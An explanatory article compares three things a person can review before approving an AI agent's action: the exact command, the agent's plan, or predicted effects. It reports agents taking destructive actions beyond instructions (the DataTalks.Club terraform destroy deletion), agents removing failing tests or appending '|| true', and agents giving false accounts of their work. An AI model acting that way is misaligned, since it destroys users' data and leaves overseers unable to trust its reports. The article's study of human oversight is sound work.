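# What human reviewers should see before approving an AI agent's action: the edit, the plan or the predicted effects

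## What an approval request can show

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a file editor, a command line, a browser or a cloud service. The model only produces text, so to act it emits a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. One task can take hundreds of these rounds, and some go badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files they could reach, including wiped drives and leaked credentials.

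Most harnesses can pause before a call runs and ask a person, the reviewer, to approve, reject or change it. This pause is an approval request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the action a model proposes, the harness's policy decision about it, and the final authorization by the service that receives it. The reviewer responds at the harness stage, so most of what they learn about the action comes from what the harness displays.

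Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a typical approval request. It has a short description, "Run the test suite", with the command, `npm test`, below it. The user can accept once, accept and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, switch to an automatic mode, or refuse. The request does not list the files the tests will write or the services they will contact.

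*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, covers 15 systems that ask for approval while the agent runs, and most of them ask about one command or one call at a time. Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. In its sample call, the tool is `get_weather` and the input is "New York". Seeing the inputs is enough to approve a weather lookup, but it may not be enough to approve a deletion.

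### Four layers of description

One action can have four different descriptions, or layers. The plan is the agent's statement of what it intends to do and in what order. The exact action is the edit, command or tool call that will run, with all its arguments. Predicted effects are the changes to the program or the world that a person or software works out before the action takes effect. Observed effects are the changes the action made, as recorded by something other than the agent.

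Even for a trivial job, the command a reviewer sees can be much more complicated than its effect. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval request contained a dense line of shell script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it does not, makes the substitution and then searches the file for both the old word and the new one. The effect was a single changed word. Short commands can hide more than long ones. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a reviewer who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

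A plan can mislead a reviewer. In one of the 290 reports, an agent set out to delete a file named "~". On a Unix command line, an unescaped tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. A plan to remove one oddly named file would have looked fine, but a careful reviewer who saw the exact command might have noticed the missing escape character.

The requirement that observed effects come from outside the agent matters because agents are poor witnesses to their own work. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction is known, Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. Zhu and Cai likewise count an agent's success and side effects as verifiable only if evidence outside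 the model's own narrative can confirm them. (A side effect is a change that the task did not call for.)

Reviewers usually can't see an action's actual effects before they approve it, but file changes can be an exception. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong's team, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, so the user can inspect what the agent did and still discard it. This works for writes and deletions, but it can't undo a read, such as when the agent has already read a password.

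### Why the text of a command can be insufficient

An action's effect, e(a, s), depends on the exact action, a, and the state of the system when the action runs, s. That state includes the files on disk, the contents of the database, the configuration and whatever earlier steps left behind. What the reviewer sees is also a function of both, r(a, s). If the display contains only the command, then r(a, s) = a, which doesn't depend on the state.

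Suppose r produces the same display for a harmless case and a harmful one, and the reviewer approves that display with probability p. The reviewer then approves the harmful action with probability p and refuses the harmless one with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is, as they would for someone who tossed a coin or approved everything. Training, seniority and more time can change p, but they cannot reduce the sum.

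The argument holds only if the reviewer has no other information that differs between the two cases. Reviewers often do. For example, a developer who set up the server that morning may remember much of s. Different outputs from r also make it possible to tell the cases apart but don't guarantee it, because the reviewer still has to notice the difference and understand it. A complete printout of the system would distinguish every case, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

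A command often doesn't show its effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that the same program can have different effects depending on its arguments and environment. In their example, `cargo build`, the ordinary build command for the Rust language, is run on a project with a malicious dependency that reads the user's private login key. Tool calls can also omit relevant information. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a call that adds an item to basket `bsk_a1b2c3`, where the reviewer sees the identifier but not the basket's contents, which are on a server. An edit to source code also shows only the changed lines, not the rest of the program that relies on them.

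An approval request can also show the history behind an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a reviewer has to know what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. According to the paper, conventional prompts show only part of what is about to happen and leave out the original permission and the earlier steps.

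A plan reflects the agent's information about the system, which may be wrong or out of date, and many different commands can fit the same plan. Predicted effects are an estimate of e(a, s), so they account for s if the software making the estimate reads the right s.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the evening of 26 February 2026, an agent destroyed the live servers and database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Nearly everything known about the case comes from the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, who published a detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* cites his post and one news story. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) adds a comment from him but no independent evidence of the sequence of events.

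The tool involved was Terraform, HashiCorp's program for creating, changing and deleting cloud resources to match a configuration the user has written. Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry in the configuration to a real resource, such as a particular server. According to HashiCorp's *State*, it uses this file to determine which changes to make.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent had recommended keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. By default, Terraform keeps its state in the current working directory, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*. Grigorev had changed computers, and his state was still on the old one.

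At around ten o'clock he let the agent run `terraform plan`, which lists proposed changes, and then `terraform apply`, which carries them out. He expected five or six new resources, but the list had a hundred, he said later in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He stopped the agent and asked why. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and was creating them all again. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it had already created some of the duplicates by the time he cancelled.

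Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates through the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. He told Rootly that he had also said not to touch production (the live system) and to show him the list first. While the deletions ran, he fetched an archive of his old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed the agent to it as a reference for telling new resources from old. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev did not notice that the old state file, which described the production platform, had replaced the current one.

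Then the agent reported that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It wrote that Terraform had created these resources, so "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI." (In the interview he recalls the wording differently, with the agent calling the one-by-one deletions boring.) The reasoning looked sound to him, and he let it go ahead. The command took the course platform offline and deleted its database, private network, server cluster and load balancers, along with the automatic snapshots he had counted on as backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

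He upgraded his AWS support contract that night, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The course answers table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

The text of `terraform destroy` has no target in it. The command removes everything that Terraform manages in the current directory, as HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* puts it, and what Terraform manages there depends on the state file. Set out by layer, the moment before the command looks like this for the state file Grigorev thought he had and for the one he did have:

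| Layer | State file from the new laptop | State file from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Remove the duplicates through Terraform, which created them | The same |
| Exact action | `terraform destroy` | The same |
| Predicted effects | Deletion of the remaining duplicates | Deletion of the production database, network, servers and load balancers |
| Observed effects | Duplicates gone, course platform running | Course platform offline, database and snapshots gone |

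The upper two rows show the information he had. They are identical in both columns, and so was everything he believed about the situation. Given the mode the agent was in, there may have been no approval request at all; he read a message and chose not to intervene. A standard request with a description and the command would have given him no information beyond what he had already read.

A list of predicted effects was available. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, `terraform plan -destroy` shows the proposed deletions without executing them. HashiCorp calls this list a "plan", but it is a computed prediction, not an agent's statement of intent. The ordinary `terraform destroy` command also prints the list, then waits for the user to type "yes". In HashiCorp's tutorial *Destroy infrastructure*, the command lists 15 resources to destroy, warns that there is no undo, and reports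 15 resources destroyed after the user confirms. Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which suggests that the deletion ran without waiting for his confirmation.

It is unclear whether he would have caught the mistake. A similar list had alarmed him earlier that evening because he knew the infrastructure already existed, but the second list would have needed closer reading. Terraform had made the duplicates from the same configuration as the originals, so many entries would probably have had the same names whichever set was listed, with different identifiers and a different total. The snapshots might not have stood out at all, because he did not know that AWS deletes them along with the database.

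Grigorev blames himself, not the agent. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run destroy, because he knows exactly what that does. The person who types the commands has usually also brought the system into its current state, but a reviewer who approves them one at a time may have missed the step that changed it.

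### The positions and what divides them

Designers and users of AI agents disagree about what a human reviewer should judge. Some think the reviewer should read the exact edit or command, since that is what will run. The Model Context Protocol's advice to show tool inputs fits this view. Others think people do better reviewing the plan or a written specification, where they can see whether the agent has understood the job before it makes hundreds of calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues for showing the combined outcome of the pending action and the relevant history, alongside the exact action. Still others would have people set limits in advance and let software review each action, as Anthropic does with a classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode.

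Grigorev now has the agent generate a Terraform plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself. He also told Rootly that the agent should not have had access to the production database.

Some of the disagreement is about how well tools can predict an action's effects. Analysis of a code change may miss consequences in files that the change does not edit, and a preview of a database or cloud operation may not match what later happens. People also disagree about how reviewers would respond to predicted effects. Seeing them might help reviewers catch more harmful proposals, or it might only make reviewers more confident when they approve, particularly if the agent wrote the summary. Every position that keeps human review also depends on how many requests a reviewer can read before approval becomes a habit.

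## The case for reviewing the exact edit or command

Some people want reviewers to read the exact edit or command because the computer executes only that, not the plan or the predicted effects. If a command would delete files that the plan and the prediction leave out, the computer will still delete them once the reviewer approves it.

The agent under review also writes the plan and the summary. In *Human review*, a glossary entry for developers who use coding agents, Pocock counts reading the diff (the differences between two versions of a text) as review, but not reading the agent's description of its work. Even if the agent describes its work honestly, the description will repeat anything the agent has misunderstood.

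Separate software can predict effects without relying on the agent's account, but its results can also mislead reviewers. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that when tests fail, agents sometimes remove them or add `|| true` to the test command, which makes the command report success whatever the result. A reviewer who checks only whether the tests passed would miss these changes, which are visible in the edit. The same guide describes code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for instance because it lacks a permission check on a path that no test reaches.

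Reviewing the exact edit or command also helps people establish who approved what after something goes wrong. The approved text doesn't change, so an investigator can compare it character by character with what ran. A plan such as "Remove the duplicates" fits many commands, and a forecast that was right when the software made it may be wrong an hour later. Grigorev's two accounts of the DataTalks.Club deletion word the agent's explanation differently, but both give the command as `terraform destroy`.

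### Tying the approval to the action

An approved text can settle a dispute only if it is the text that ran. Approval binding is the rule that each approval covers only one exact action.

A harness can use a hash to check that the call it runs is the one the reviewer approved. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice it changes if even one character of the data changes. The harness assembles the full call, *a*, including the tool's name, every argument, and the folder and account it will use. It shows the call to the reviewer and, on approval, stores the fingerprint H(a). Just before execution, it computes the fingerprint of the call about to run, H(a′), and proceeds only if H(a′) = H(a). If the agent has changed an argument, even to fix a typo, the reviewer gets a new request. Each approval should also expire after one use, so that approval for one payment can't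 be reused to repeat it.

The display has to come from the same data as the fingerprint. If the harness cuts off a long command or substitutes a paraphrase, the fingerprint covers text the reviewer did not see. Current tools sometimes display something different from what they run.

Some command arguments refer to content that can change after approval. For example, an agent could rewrite the script behind `python3 setup.py` without altering the command, so the fingerprint has to cover the script's contents as well. A request to install the "latest" version of a package has the same weakness, which specifying an exact version number fixes. A standing permission, such as Claude Code's option to stop asking about commands that begin the same way, does not tie approval to an exact command, because it covers many commands that the reviewer mostly hasn't seen.

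Binding approval to an exact command keeps the action from changing, but the state of the system can still change, so checking the command alone would not have stopped Grigorev's `terraform destroy`.

### What a line diff shows and hides

Reviewers usually see a code edit as a line diff, a comparison of the old and new text that marks the removed and added lines and shows a few unchanged lines around them for context. The diff includes every character that differs between the two versions, even changes in spacing that have no effect. This is one reason some tools compare the structure of the program instead.

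A diff does not show code that the edit affects but does not change. Suppose a shop's program has a function that returns a customer's discount as 0.1, and an agent changes it to return 10 because percentages are easier to read. The diff is one line long and looks harmless. It does not include the checkout code, which is in another file and still multiplies the price by 1 minus the discount. The checkout used to charge 0.9 times the price. Now it charges −9 times the price, so the shop owes the customer money.

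Pocock's own example has the same gap. An agent reported in its summary that it had deleted dead code (code that nothing uses), but a generated file called the deleted function. Pocock uses the story to argue for reading the diff. The diff would have shown the deletion, but the reviewer would still have had to search elsewhere for the caller.

The edit also doesn't show the configuration and data that the code uses. For example, a line that reads a time limit from a settings file looks the same whether the limit is one second or one day.

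A diff of the finished work also leaves out the commands that the agent ran. The agent may have installed packages, altered a test database or sent data over the network without any of this showing in the final patch. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) reviewed 50 documents about how agents are changing pull requests, which developers use to submit edits for review before merging them into the main code. Most of the documents came from vendors, project maintainers and practitioners, and 22 of the 50 named the loss of the prompts, actions and decisions behind a patch as a problem. One company, Entire, now saves the agent's transcript and tool calls with each change, but none of the 22 documents tested whether such records help reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment comparing the diff alone with the diff plus the prompt, a short rationale or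 the full record.

A reviewer who wants to approve each exact action can't leave it all until the end, because the agent has already run its commands by the time the patch is ready.

### What reviewers want to know about a change

For *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012) surveyed 180 developers, testers and program managers at Microsoft about what they needed to know to judge someone else's edit. Participants rated 15 questions about a change on two scales from 0 to 3, one for importance and one for how hard the answer was to get. Only "does this change break any code elsewhere?" scored above 2 on both. The reason for the change was the most important thing to know but also the easiest to find out, provided the change came with an informative description.

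In follow-up interviews, 23 participants described how they looked for breakage. Mostly they ran tests, whose usefulness depends on how thorough the test suite is, or traced the callers of the changed code by hand, which could turn up more callers than they could check. They wanted to look up definitions and references from inside the diff view, which is a reason to add information to the diff but not to replace it.

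*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is a broader study, also at Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, and only five were about security. The 14% figure doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers caught, but some participants complained in interviews that reviewers commented on formatting and missed real mistakes.

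Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap mainly to understanding. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of a change, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. One explained that judging a small change often means reading much more code than the change contains. Some also distrusted colleagues' descriptions of their changes. One developer remarked that "people can say they are doing one thing" while doing many more. The same argument applies to relying on an agent's summary.

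Neither study tested whether showing effects helps reviewers catch more defects. Researchers have also since paid less attention to understanding code changes as a separate task. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 60 code-review datasets from before large language models covered change understanding. Only one of the 31 datasets since then includes it as a standalone task, although broader tasks often test it indirectly.

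### The order of the files

Even a complete diff has to show the changed files in some order, and most review tools list them alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a file's position affects how well people review it. They first analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for factors such as the number of changed lines.

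They then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped the two files. They also renamed the files so the order still looked alphabetical. One bug was a faulty condition in a discount function. According to the comment above the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2.

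When the discount file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it (the number who found it divided by the number who did not) fell by 64%, from about 1.55 to 0.56. For the other bug, a missing `break` statement that let the program run on into the wrong case, detection was 52% when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters thought the file's position had not affected whether they found the discount bug.

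The overall detection rate matters at least as much to the case for reviewing exact edits. Both bugs were visible in the text and no file was longer than 63 lines, but only 26 of the 106 participants found both bugs, and 30 found neither.

In real projects, the effect of file position on later bugs looks much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to touch each file was a bug fix, which it took as a sign that the first review had missed something. This happened for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% in thirtieth, a very weak association. The measure is rough because it identifies bug fixes by keywords such as "fix" and "error". The number of files had a clearer effect on reviewers' attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%,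 which compounds to a drop of about 60% over ten extra files.

### Too much text to read

The main objection to reviewing exact edits is that agents produce more of them than people can read. Agents started 110 million pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. These figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

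Older figures still circulate, and their dates matter because growth has been so fast. Treude and Baltes report more than 17 million agent pull requests a month and date the figure to June 2026, the month of the news article they cite. It probably describes March, since a sixth of 110 million is about 18 million. The 60 million figure in GitHub's review guide is the number of reviews its Copilot tool has carried out, not the number of pull requests agents have written.

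The individual changes are also large. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that agents' contributions were larger than humans'. Treude and Baltes cite data from Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, which compared periods of low and high AI use at the same organizations. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests went through without review. Treude and Baltes caution that the second figure could partly reflect reviews outside the pull request, for example in a conversation with the agent.

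People who favor reviewing the exact edit can accept that nobody will read every line. GitHub's guide gives a reviewer about ten minutes for an agent's pull request. The reviewer starts with the size of the change, checks whether it weakens the tests, searches for new functions that duplicate existing ones, and then follows one critical path through the code from input to output. But the guide notes that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, and reviewing their output at ten minutes each would take two hours.

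The exact text should stay available beneath whatever summary the reviewer reads first. A reviewer who doubts the statement "removed dead code" can then open the deletion and check whether anything still calls that code, and an investigator can later see what the approval covered. Neither is possible if the system keeps only the summary. But the exact text can't prevent a bad approval if nobody opens it. If reviewers mostly read the summary, their decisions will depend on its quality, and the exact text will serve mainly for spot checks and investigations.

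## The case for reviewing the plan or the specification

By the time a reviewer sees a diff, the agent has chosen an approach. If it misunderstood the task, the code can be free of errors and still be useless. Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026), which introduces a planning agent for the Visual Studio editor, describes a developer who finds no errors in a dozen changed files but wanted the job done another way. The developer could have spotted the mismatch in a plan before the agent wrote any code.

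Plans are also short. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files, produced plans with a median length of two steps on three sets of test tasks, and the longest had nine. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, argue that because a run can take anywhere from minutes to hours, clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand is much more efficient than correcting it afterwards. A plan can also prompt users to share something they hadn't thought to mention. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step.

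For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same technology company. Developers put effort into planning to save themselves review and repair later. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it, and make a different decision hours later in another. A reviewer looking at each part's diff separately might not notice the inconsistency.

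A diff also omits the reasoning behind a change. A post on the blog The Typical Set compares reading a diff to judging a conclusion without seeing the argument for it. The reviewer doesn't learn what the agent tried, which options it rejected or what trade-offs it accepted. If the agent adds a database, for example, the reviewer can check that the code uses it properly but can't tell whether the agent considered the one the company already runs.

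Plans only partly fill this gap. Ronacher (2025) found in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that Claude Code's planning instructions told the agent to "include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives." Reviewers who want to judge the rejected options have to ask for them. A plan written in advance also can't include what the agent learns while working.

### How plan review works

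In Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the sub-agent that will carry it out. If the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers, for example, a web-browsing agent finds the papers in the first step and a coding agent creates the file in the second. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. Execution starts only when the user accepts the plan.

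Mozannar and colleagues wrote the steps in plain language so that users could understand them. A plan in the form of a Python program would be more flexible but harder to read.

Coding agents follow much the same sequence. They read the existing code, ask questions, write a plan that the developer can edit, and wait for approval. *Plan Mode*, a documentation page for the AI code editor Cursor, recommends planning for tasks that touch many files or have several valid approaches, but not for quick changes. If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor advises reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than fixing the result.

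Tools differ in how firmly they stop the agent from acting before approval. When Ronacher examined Claude Code in December 2025, the agent still had its editing tools in plan mode and was repeatedly instructed to edit only the plan file. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the option to bypass permission checks is available.

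When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how much they will review afterwards. The first option normally starts the work in automatic mode, where a classifier rather than the user reviews actions. Another lets the user review each edit, and a third sends the agent back to planning. Someone who picks the first option may not have to decide anything else until the work is finished.

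### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That seems right, since people who approve by reflex wouldn't reject so many plans. But rejection rates don't measure how often users catch mistakes.

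Suppose a share q of proposals is bad, reviewers reject a share d of the bad ones, and they also reject a share f of the good ones. The overall rejection rate is

R = qd + (1 − q)f.

The rejection rate R isn't enough to work out d, the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch. A 39% rate could come from perfect reviewers who see bad plans 39% of the time (q = 0.39, d = 1, f = 0), or from reviewers who reject 39% of all plans at random (d = f = 0.39). A 3% rate could also come from perfect reviewers, if exactly 3% of commands were bad.

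People also reject plans because of personal preference. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI and found that they often edited plans before execution, usually to add their own preferences. In Claude Code, users ask for a change to a plan by choosing to keep planning, so the 39% may include many developers who found nothing wrong but preferred another approach.

A plan covers a whole task and includes many choices a reviewer could disagree with, while most permission requests, as Anthropic notes, are probably for safe, routine commands. Even a very careful reviewer would reject few of those. Anthropic tested detection by planting dangerous commands among permission requests, but that experiment did not cover plans.

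### An experiment on plan review

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning improves their judgment and the agent's results. The study analysed data from 248 participants recruited online. Each worked through six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan, with an agent that acted on simulated services. The agent was built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. Three of its initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

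The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One could edit the plan, one could correct each action during execution, one could do both and one could do neither. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The table gives the share of runs with a correct result for all six tasks together and for three of them, as reported by He and colleagues.

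| Task | Could change nothing | Could correct actions | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Plan editing made no significant difference overall. It helped with the currency task, where the original plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Editing did harm on the alarm task, because some participants damaged a correct plan.

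Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. Yet average plan quality, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5, fell slightly, from 3.8 without editing to 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could edit.

Editing also didn't help people judge which plans to trust. The two groups that couldn't edit barely distinguished good plans from bad, with between 79% and 97% of participants trusting each flawed plan and between 81% and 97% trusting each correct one. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy. One participant said they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine."

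Some of that trust was more justified than it sounds. The researchers counted trust in any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, but one such plan, for paying a credit card bill, led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan never worked without editing, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the strongest reason for reviewing plans, which is to catch an agent's misunderstanding of the user's goals. Participants worked from task descriptions the researchers gave them, so they had no goals of their own for the agent to misunderstand. The experiment tested whether people notice missing or badly specified steps, and most did not.

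Mozannar and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they simulated the user with a second language model that had access to a human-written solution plan for each task. The simulated user raised Magentic-UI's success rate on 162 test questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. But it could also help during execution, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, so planning accounts for only part of the gain.

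### Reading a specification instead of the code

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a logical language, of what a program must do. A program called a verifier can try to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, not just the inputs in a test suite. If the proof succeeds, a reviewer who trusts the verifier can read the specification instead of the code, however much code the agent wrote.

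The specification then has to cover everything the reviewer cares about, including what should stay the same. *AutoFrame*, a paper on program verification, uses the example of a bank account with an operation `deposit(sum)`. A natural specification is that the new balance equals the old balance plus the deposit:

`balance = old balance + sum`

Suppose an agent writes this code:

```
deposit(sum):
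    balance := balance + sum
    overdraft_limit := 0
```

The verifier accepts it, because the balance is right. But the customer has also lost their overdraft, and nothing in the specification forbids that.

One fix is to add a condition for each property that should stay the same, such as `overdraft_limit = old overdraft_limit`. For an account with n properties, that means n − 1 extra conditions for this operation alone. If the program has m operations that each change one property, it needs m(n − 1) extra conditions, and a programmer who adds a property has to revisit all m operations. The lack of a simple way to specify that a procedure changes nothing else is known as the frame problem. *"And nothing else changes"*, by Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, describes how it makes specifications long, cumbersome and hard to change.

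Many specification languages now have a shorthand called a frame clause. In the notation of *AutoFrame* (2018), adding `only balance` means that the operation may change the balance and nothing else. The verifier would now reject the agent's code. A frame clause therefore rules out side effects in the data the verifier tracks, but not necessarily others, such as sending an email.

Frame clauses are still hard to get right. If a programmer later adds a special type of account, such as a savings account, whose deposits also update the date of the last transaction, `only balance` no longer holds. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), a history of a research group that builds verification tools, calls the clauses tedious to write and to adapt as software changes. A researcher there ran an automatic analysis on a library with handwritten clauses and found that some listed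 properties the code never changed and a few missed real changes.

*AutoFrame* proposes to derive the clause automatically from the code. That saves effort, but for the faulty deposit it would produce `only balance, overdraft_limit`, since the code changes both. The reviewer would still have to notice that `overdraft_limit` doesn't belong, although that is easier than finding the problem in a long program.

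If an agent writes both the specification and the code, it might build the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof would still succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this risk by giving language models a written requirement and code that violated it. A faithful specification should have made verification fail because of the error in the code. Stronger models wrote more specifications that the checking tool accepted, but these did not reliably match the requirement.

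*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. But people can find specifications hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether a set of logical rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game. They were right 45% of the time on average. They also leaned towards approval, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. These rules about movement over time may be harder to read than an equation about a bank balance, so the 45% may not apply to ordinary code.

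Software can help check specifications. *Intent Formalization* describes an evaluation in which automated measures of specification quality found five faulty specifications that human labellers had missed. A tool could also present the user with concrete questions, such as whether a $50 deposit should ever change the overdraft limit.

### When a correct plan goes wrong

An agent can carry out a correct plan with a wrong argument, such as the wrong account number. He et al. examined 717 runs whose plans had the top quality rating, and 235 of them, about a third, still produced the wrong result. In 48.9% of those failures, the agent chose the right actions but got at least one argument wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. An invalid action will often just cause an error, but a valid one with the wrong account number goes through.

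Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but a reviewer who sees only the plan still can't catch the remaining ones if the plan omits the arguments. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often selected an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting people correct the agent's actions helped, while letting them edit the plan did not (see table).

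Some developers nevertheless treat the plan as a record of what the agent did. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on plans when reviewing finished work, and judged the quality of the output by how good the plan seemed. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people who accepted wrong answers often cited the agent's reasonable process.

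Supporters of plan review can reply that software should check whether each action stays within the approved plan. The harness would run an action only if the plan permits it, and otherwise ask the user. Magentic-UI has a loose version of this. Its Orchestrator repeatedly assesses progress and asks the user to approve a new plan if it decides one is needed. A separate guard asks for approval before irreversible or potentially harmful actions, even if they are part of the plan. But the Orchestrator is a language model, so it can misjudge whether the work is still on track.

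How much such a check catches depends on how specific the plan is. A plan to "remove the duplicates" could permit `terraform destroy`, but a plan to "delete these six resources through the AWS tool", followed by their identifiers, would rule it out. The planning instructions Ronacher found in Claude Code call for the paths of the critical files to be modified, and a harness could compare that list with the files the agent edits. This would catch a change to an unlisted file, but not a wrong value in a listed one, such as a discount of 10 instead of 0.1. The plan would have to include the value for the check to catch that error, and a plan with every value would be nearly as long as the diff. He et al. suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step, so that users can see what actions their edits to the plan would lead to.

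Even a reliable check only leaves the decision to the user. At DataTalks.Club, a check against the original plan would have paused the work when the agent switched from the AWS tool to Terraform. But Grigorev had already read the agent's explanation for the switch and found it convincing.

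## The case for reviewing predicted effects

People approving an agent's action mostly care about what it will change. To learn that from a command or a plan, they have to work out the consequences themselves. Supporters of reviewing predicted effects want software to do this and show reviewers the result. Grigorev, for example, read a sensible explanation for running `terraform destroy`, but he had no list of what the command would delete to check that explanation against.

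A reviewer who judges an action from its text has to estimate its effect, which depends on the system's state, and then decide whether that effect is acceptable. Software can often make a better estimate, because it can read the state and count thousands of records without losing track. The reviewer knows what the task was for, and so is usually better placed to decide whether the effect is acceptable.

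Suppose an agent asks to run `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01'` to delete dormant accounts. The command fits the plan, and a reviewer would find no mistake in it. But the company started recording logins only recently, and its database holds a placeholder date of 1970 for everyone who hasn't signed in since. The command would delete 41,000 of the 43,000 customers. A reviewer who saw those two numbers would probably stop the deletion, even without knowing about the placeholder date.

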